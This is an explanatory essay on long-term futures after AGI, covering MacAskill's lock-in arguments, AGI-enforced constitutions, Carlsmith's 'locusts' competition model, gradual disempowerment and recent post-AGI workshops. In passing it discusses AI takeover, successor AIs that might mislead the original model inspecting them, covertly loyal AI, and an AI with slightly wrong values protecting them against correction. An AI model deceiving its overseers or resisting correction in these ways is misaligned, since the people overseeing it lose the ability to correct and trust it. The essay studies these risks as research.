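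Moorhouse replied that asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is a useful rule of thumb, but that people needn't do whatever makes one most likely. He finds it plausible to worry that maximising that chance might mean giving one group all the power and hoping it chose well. He hopes that aiming for a great future and improving an ordinary one will usually call for similar actions, such as preventing anyone from gaining too much power. If he is right, people can often choose what to do next without knowing how small the target is. They would still need to know when dividing money between survival and the quality of the future, or when deciding whether to settle for a common-sense utopia.

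Some readers might draw the more dangerous conclusion that if the target is small and other people won't aim at it, anyone who thinks they know where it is should seize as much power as they can. Forethought answers that an ordinary person who increased their power a hundredfold would still control almost nothing, and might bring the future only about a millionth of the way to their ideal. If people's values do tend to converge, that person could probably do more good by making catastrophe less likely or helping others think well. This answer works for almost everyone, but not for the few people who might gain a large share of the world's power, such as the head of a leading AI company.

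## What becomes permanent and what survives competition

People can leave the question of what a good future contains to wiser descendants only if those descendants will still be free to answer it. They could lose that freedom if whoever holds power early on makes a choice that nobody can later undo. Even without such a choice, competition might slowly remove whatever doesn't help its owners win.

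A common reply is that the effects of what people do now will "wash out" over thousands of years. People who say this usually make an exception for extinction and conclude that humanity should concentrate on surviving. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that the effects of extinction are also less likely to last than they seem. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Taking both chances as 50%, there is a 25% chance that the region would stay empty (0.5 × 0.5). If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is therefore worth about 75% less than it first appears.

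MacAskill makes a similar point about an AI takeover. The AI would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who calls the takeover a long-term disaster is judging that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to judge between, say, a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China. A critic could answer that any two human societies are more alike than either is like a society of machines. MacAskill replies that human futures could still differ enormously in value.

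### How an early choice could last

Lock-in usually means that some feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. MacAskill finds the word awkward, because a dictator who could change the law but never will has fixed the future just as firmly as one who can't. He borrows a looser definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature becomes locked in when people can mostly predict how it will turn out, but couldn't have before. His 2022 book warned of "value lock-in", a time when the values that control people's actions stop changing. Hanson complained in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill was conflating different things.

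MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen, although the constant rise and fall of empires and religions seems to count against it. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which looks unpredictable until the ball settles. People have failed to control the distant future for specific reasons, and he thinks technology could remove most of them.

| Why control has failed so far | What might change |
|---|---|
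| Rulers die | A cure for ageing, or digital copies of people |
| Children want different things from their parents | Designers choose what new minds want |
| People change their minds | People edit their own beliefs and make them unshakeable |
| Institutions drift from their founders' aims | AGI enforces the original rules |
| New inventions upset the existing order | Inventors run out of major things to invent |
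| Rivals compete for power | One group dominates the world |
| Outsiders invade | Defence becomes permanently easier than attack |

He imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then putting a copy in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Such a regime would face no succession crisis and no disloyal generals. It might not even need secret police, because designers could give new citizens a sincere love of the regime.

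Lock-in can happen without a tyrant. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If morality advances the same way, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's values might end moral progress.

Space could have a similar effect. If each star system is easy to defend, whoever gets there first can keep it indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that the energy the sun puts out in minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and on to other galaxies, so the first claims could follow soon after superintelligence. Auctioning star systems instead would favour whoever was richest in the year of the auction.

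### What a permanent constitution would need

Suppose a single government dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last for ever. MacAskill describes how it could use an AGI to enforce the text. For this to work, all of the following have to be true:

- Engineers can give an AGI the goal of enforcing this constitution, and can tell that they have succeeded.
- The AGI commands enough force. Every military and police robot obeys the constitution, and the AGI can find and stop anyone building robots that don't.
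- Copies of the AGI survive in several places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
- The AGIs doing the enforcing keep their original goals as they learn. To check, the government can reload the original and consult it, which MacAskill compares to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court.
- The original gives usable answers to questions its makers never considered.
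- No outsider becomes strong enough to overthrow the arrangement.

Nobody can yet meet the first condition, as the long dispute over alignment shows. A government that got it slightly wrong could make permanent something that nobody had chosen. The fourth condition looks fragile over long periods, because the original would have to inspect successors that knew far more than it did and might be able to mislead it. The fifth would be hard to meet even if the machines were honest. Madison's ghost could explain what he meant by a free press, but he had no view on whether a million copies of one digital mind should have a million votes. Any answer he gave would be a new decision, so the constitution would change even though its wording stayed the same.

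MacAskill would still count that as lasting influence, since Madison's way of thinking would decide the question. Two rival countries could also use the method for a treaty, if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs obeyed it. Some such treaties would be welcome because they could prevent wars, and they wouldn't have to last forever.

### From ten years to a million

A government wouldn't need all this at the start. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" is the point at which rulers can use each period in power to secure a longer one. The leaders of a world government might at first be confident of staying in power for only 10 years, but in that time they could find ways to secure another 20, then 40, and so on.

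Whether rulers could hold power permanently depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in each term. If every term lasts 10 years, their chance of ruling for 1,000 years is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9^100). If each term is twice as long as the one before, 17 terms cover more than a million years, and they have about a 17% chance of lasting that long (0.9^17). If they also halve the risk each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of ruling forever. So the rulers must keep getting better at holding power, faster than new threats appear. Past rulers managed this for a while and then fell, so MacAskill has to rely on future technology to explain why later rulers wouldn't fall too.

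He thinks the founders of the United States might turn out to have shaped the distant future roughly as they wished. Their liberal values have lasted in recognisable form for about 250 years, and the country could win the race to superintelligence and build those values into AGI-enforced institutions.

The same process could serve a better purpose. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that a short period of reflection could grow into longer ones, much as the delegates keep extending the constitutional convention. At first, it might be hard to tell whether a group wants ten more years to think or ten more years in power, because the request would be the same.

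### Why this century

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be. It is as if three equally important coin tosses would decide the future's value and one were about to happen. He thinks most of this reduction will come from things other than extinction or AI takeover.

His estimate starts with the probability of AGI. In August 2025 he cited Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also thinks AGI will more likely than not bring explosive technological and industrial growth. This could begin with an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. A country with a small lead could then soon be far ahead of everyone else, and would probably act to protect its position.

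Rulers would also have respectable reasons to increase their control. If anyone could make a biological weapon, citizens might welcome mass surveillance, and the rulers could keep it after the danger had passed. Longer lives would add a selfish motive, since a leader who expected to live for thousands of years would have much more to lose by retiring. And people who believe in their cause may think it reckless to leave the future undecided. Neither a liberal government nor a fascist one would want to risk the other taking over in 300 years.

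Attempts to make a creed permanent are common in history. MacAskill mentions the crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. This shows that rulers can destroy a set of values permanently, but preserving one is harder. The medieval Church still lost half of Europe to the Protestants two centuries later.

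### Keeping choices open

*How to make the future better*, the sequel to *Persistent Path-Dependence*, lists what people might do. Much of its advice is to delay anything irreversible, including the settlement of space.

MacAskill wants to stop small groups from using AI to seize power. Leaders could build AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law, and could make that loyalty impossible to detect. A few people could also gain sole access to the AI that is best at strategy or cyberattacks. Governments could require AI to refuse to help with coups, buy military AI from several suppliers, and prevent even senior executives from secretly changing a model.

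He would also put an expiry date on major new laws and institutions. Thomas Jefferson told Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, and this temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They started negotiating permanent agreements after five years and brought them into force four years later. If AIs think much faster than people, a law might instead expire after a fixed amount of computation.

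An expiry date on a government's powers protects people only if they can still refuse to renew them when the date arrives. A government at lock-in escape velocity would use the 19 years to secure its renewal. Temporary powers therefore need limits on what the holder can do before they expire, such as a ban on changing who commands the police.

The most ambitious suggestion is to slow the intelligence explosion. MacAskill thinks most leaders would prefer a slower pace. An economy that doubled every six months would be about 1,000 times as large after five years, and few politicians could expect to stay in charge through that. Each country would be tempted to cheat, but its rivals would probably notice and could speed up in response.

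He argues that the United States should want to share the gains, because a guaranteed 80% of very large gains is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of them. As with Drexler's Paretotopia, this holds only if the country values each additional gain less the more it already has.

Some things will be settled early whatever people do, so MacAskill also suggests ways to settle them well. He would like AI systems to care about doing what is right while remaining unsure what that is. If such a system reasoned about ethics in a slightly wrong way, it might correct itself, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values would probably protect them. His proposal can conflict with the good reasons companies have to prefer AI that is predictable and accepts correction.

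Voting rules are a less exotic example. Researchers have known for decades about better methods than letting each voter name one candidate, such as letting voters approve as many as they like. Few large institutions have adopted them, because a new rule would change who wins. Rules people choose for the first institutions after AGI might last for the same reason.

MacAskill warns that many of his ideas may prove misguided or even harmful. The hardest requirement in his case is that an effect be predictably good as well as lasting. He suggests removing unnecessary regulations so that democracies develop AI faster than autocracies, but also slowing AI down. A large lead could give a democracy room to pause later, or it could start an arms race and leave one country with unchecked power. He sees this problem and prefers a lead shared among several companies or democratic allies. Still, two people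 who accepted his argument about permanence could work against each other, one to speed up AI in democracies and the other to slow it down.

### Good values against locusts

In "Can Goodness Compete?", a July 2025 talk at a workshop on life after AGI, Carlsmith asks what would happen if nobody locked anything in. He imagines agents that want only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. He calls them locusts, though he later regretted the insulting name.

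He thinks people will be worse than machines at nearly every job, but he doesn't think that is the deepest problem. Parents can hire a security guard to protect their child without being good at fighting themselves. The guard does the work, and the parents' values direct it. AI could work for people in the same way. The question is what happens when equally capable AI works for agents with worse values.

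One hopeful answer is that good agents can copy whatever strategies work. Suppose someone who wants a universe full of happiness is competing with an AI that wants to make paperclips. Both need resources first, so they can behave identically until it is time to make happy minds or paperclips. Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. When competition wastes both sides' resources, as in an arms race, they can also agree to stop.

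The assumption fails for locusts because they don't want the resources for anything. If burning a galaxy for fuel would get them to the next one 1% faster, they would burn it. At close to the speed of light, a 1% advantage means reaching a galaxy a billion light years away about ten million years before a more careful rival. Good agents couldn't copy this without destroying what they hoped to use, and they couldn't negotiate with locusts, because locusts like burning galaxies.

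Less extreme rivals could have advantages too. They might be willing to lie and steal, have no fragile human bodies to protect, or never ask whether their methods cause suffering.

### A gap of one percentage point

Even a modest difference in values can matter. Suppose two groups each start with half of all wealth and earn 3% a year on it. One group, the growers, reinvests everything. The other, the gardeners, spends a third of its income on parks, music and looking after the old, so its wealth grows by 2% a year.

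| Years | Gardeners' wealth | Growers' wealth | Gardeners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 19 | 27% |
| 250 | 141 | 1,619 | 8% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 2.6 million | 0.8% |

After 500 years the gardeners hold less than 1% of total wealth, although they are 20,000 times richer than when they began. If all they want is parks and music, they have done very well. But the growers can now outbid them for anything scarce, and could field 131 soldiers for every one of the gardeners'.

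A tax could prevent this. If the growers gave the gardeners 0.5% of their wealth every year, both groups would grow at 2.5% and stay equal. The tax is small, but it needs a government that the growers can't overpower or buy. If the payments ever stopped, a gap would start to open.

The groups could instead divide the territory at the start. Nobody can grow at 3% for ever in a limited space, so the growers would eventually fill their half and stop. The division works only if the gardeners can defend their border against the growers, who would fill their half much sooner.

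The gardeners could also copy the growers and put off spending. They would keep their half of the wealth, but after 500 years without parks they may no longer want any. Carlsmith worries about this kind of change, in which people come to value for its own sake something they first wanted only as a means.

A right to leave wouldn't help, because nobody in either group wants to.

### Would stopping the locusts be worse?

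Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require people to prevent or restrain some kinds of competition. They might forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values, or limit how fast groups can expand and build weapons. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. The people in control could be incompetent or tyrannical, and they might suppress harmless newcomers along with dangerous ones.

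How much control people need depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space. One reader of the talk put the chance that defence is easier at about 80%, and concluded that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is struck by how many people feel confident about which would be easier in wars between star systems. A 20% loss would also justify a good deal of caution.

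He considers whether a world of locusts would be as bleak as it sounds. The locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that can model itself is conscious. They might also cooperate when it benefited them. But kindness to the weak rarely helps win wars, and he offers missiles as a counterexample to some people's hope that whatever works well is also beautiful. He thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly turn out terribly, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it.

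An audience member objected that markets are competitive and give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets do this in proportion to how much money people have. In the example above, the market of year 500 would give the growers what they want.

A ban on locusts would have to last for as long as anyone could create them. An expiry date like Jefferson's would be dangerous, because a single lapse might be enough to let them spread. So people who want to leave the future open may still have to make a few rules permanent, and those rules could fail in all the ways an AGI-enforced constitution could. They can leave open which arts, religions or kinds of family will flourish, but perhaps not who is allowed to expand without limit.

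### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without any locusts or hostile AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that step-by-step progress in AI could erode human influence over the systems that run society, and that this could end in existential catastrophe. Present trends and incentives might be enough to cause this, even without a single dramatic advance.

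A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army has to keep most of them fairly content. Suppose companies then replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and the army replaces soldiers with robots because they are safer to send into battle. Each decision seems reasonable, but the government now gets its money from a few companies and its security from machines, so it can ignore its citizens much more easily. They might still be able to vote but find that voting no longer changes much.

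Carlsmith thinks this worry is clearest when framed as a problem of competition. Even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, owners who kept slower and more expensive humans involved would lose to those who didn't.

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for more research, international coordination and thorough regulation. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, points out that accounts of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power, which may not hold. If millions of people lost their incomes, companies would lose customers, and angry voters might elect politicians who promised to stop AI. Such a crisis could stop this process, but only if it came while voters and customers still mattered. That is a reason to worry about a loss of influence slow enough to cause no crisis.

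### Does rivalry between states erode welfare?

Two speakers at the July 2025 workshop disagreed about how competition affects governments. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe. An attendee, Schaeffer (2025), summarized the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions over time. Under enough pressure, a harmless-looking technology can make life worse by giving an advantage to states that treat people badly. For example, if a device that monitors workers' health also let employers push them to their physical limit, a state that allowed this might outproduce one that didn't.

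Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". The early steps of its argument are hard to deny, but the conclusion depends on how often cruelty makes a state stronger. Liberal democracies have competed well over the past hundred years, partly because healthy and educated citizens are productive. Carlsmith doubts that a hundred years is long enough to judge, and democracies could lose this advantage once states no longer need productive citizens.

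In a reply to MacInnes, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI argued that when only two states compete, they can reach a stable balance that protects their citizens' welfare. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies which strategies spread when successful ones multiply.

A simple example, which isn't Patell's model, suggests why the number of states might matter. Suppose states protect welfare as long as all their rivals do, but each has a 1% chance every year of getting a government that abandons it regardless. With two states, the chance that at least one gets such a government in a given year is about 2%. With 50 states, it is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). Even with two, the chance over a century is about 87%, so they would need some way to restore the balance after one of them broke it. A world with only two powers also has fewer places to escape to if both go wrong.

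### Has anyone proposed a plausible path?

The computer scientist David Duvenaud organised the July workshop with Kulveit, Nora Ammann and Raymond Douglas. Afterwards Duvenaud said nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. As far as he could see, the best plan was still to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held. He feared the event would make it look as if experts had the problem under control.

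This is one researcher's opinion. Most of the talks lasted less than fifteen minutes, too short to set out a route to a good future, but several speakers offered parts of one. Richard Ngo suggested that people and much more powerful beings might live together as children and parents do. When someone asked how the powerful beings would come to care, Ngo said, by Schaeffer's account, that there was a lot of work to do. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI company Transluce, proposed filling the internet with examples of AI behaving well, so that later models would learn from them. Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented evidence that AI can entrench opinions without anyone intending it, because people copy what models write and models then learn from those people.

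The organisers held a second workshop in San Diego in December 2025. In its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, they asked what governments would have to do to counteract AI's other effects. One organiser wrote afterwards that nobody had good answers about how the world could be nice for humans, but that people were starting to agree on useful ways to approach the question. Beren Millidge gave as one reason for hope that many animals share a lot of our values. If evolution keeps arriving at similar values, competition may not destroy all of them.

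Participants also discussed the cost of giving everyone in the world a basic income. Paying eight billion people $10,000 a year each would cost $80 trillion, which is most of what the world economy now produces. A commenter replied that 1% of the AI companies would eventually be enough to support everyone well. Both could be right, because if the economy grew a hundredfold, the same payment would take less than 1% of it. The organiser worried about the years before then, and about whether people who needed the money would still have any way to insist on it.

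*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a third meeting, in Berkeley in May 2026. Its question, the same as Carlsmith's, was whether any stable arrangement preserves human values that give no competitive advantage. The programme included Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and a talk on how a pause in AGI development would work. The Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, a workshop held alongside a machine learning conference in Seoul, aimed to map positive futures and close the gap between what AI can do and who benefits from it.

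The most specific recent proposals concern money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) classifies the main ideas for sharing the gains with everyone if AGI takes people's jobs and most income goes to the owners of machines. Sharing the gains could support people who had no savings when their jobs disappeared. But the paper sets aside how the state would raise the revenue. A state that no longer needed its citizens' work might also need a reason to keep paying them.
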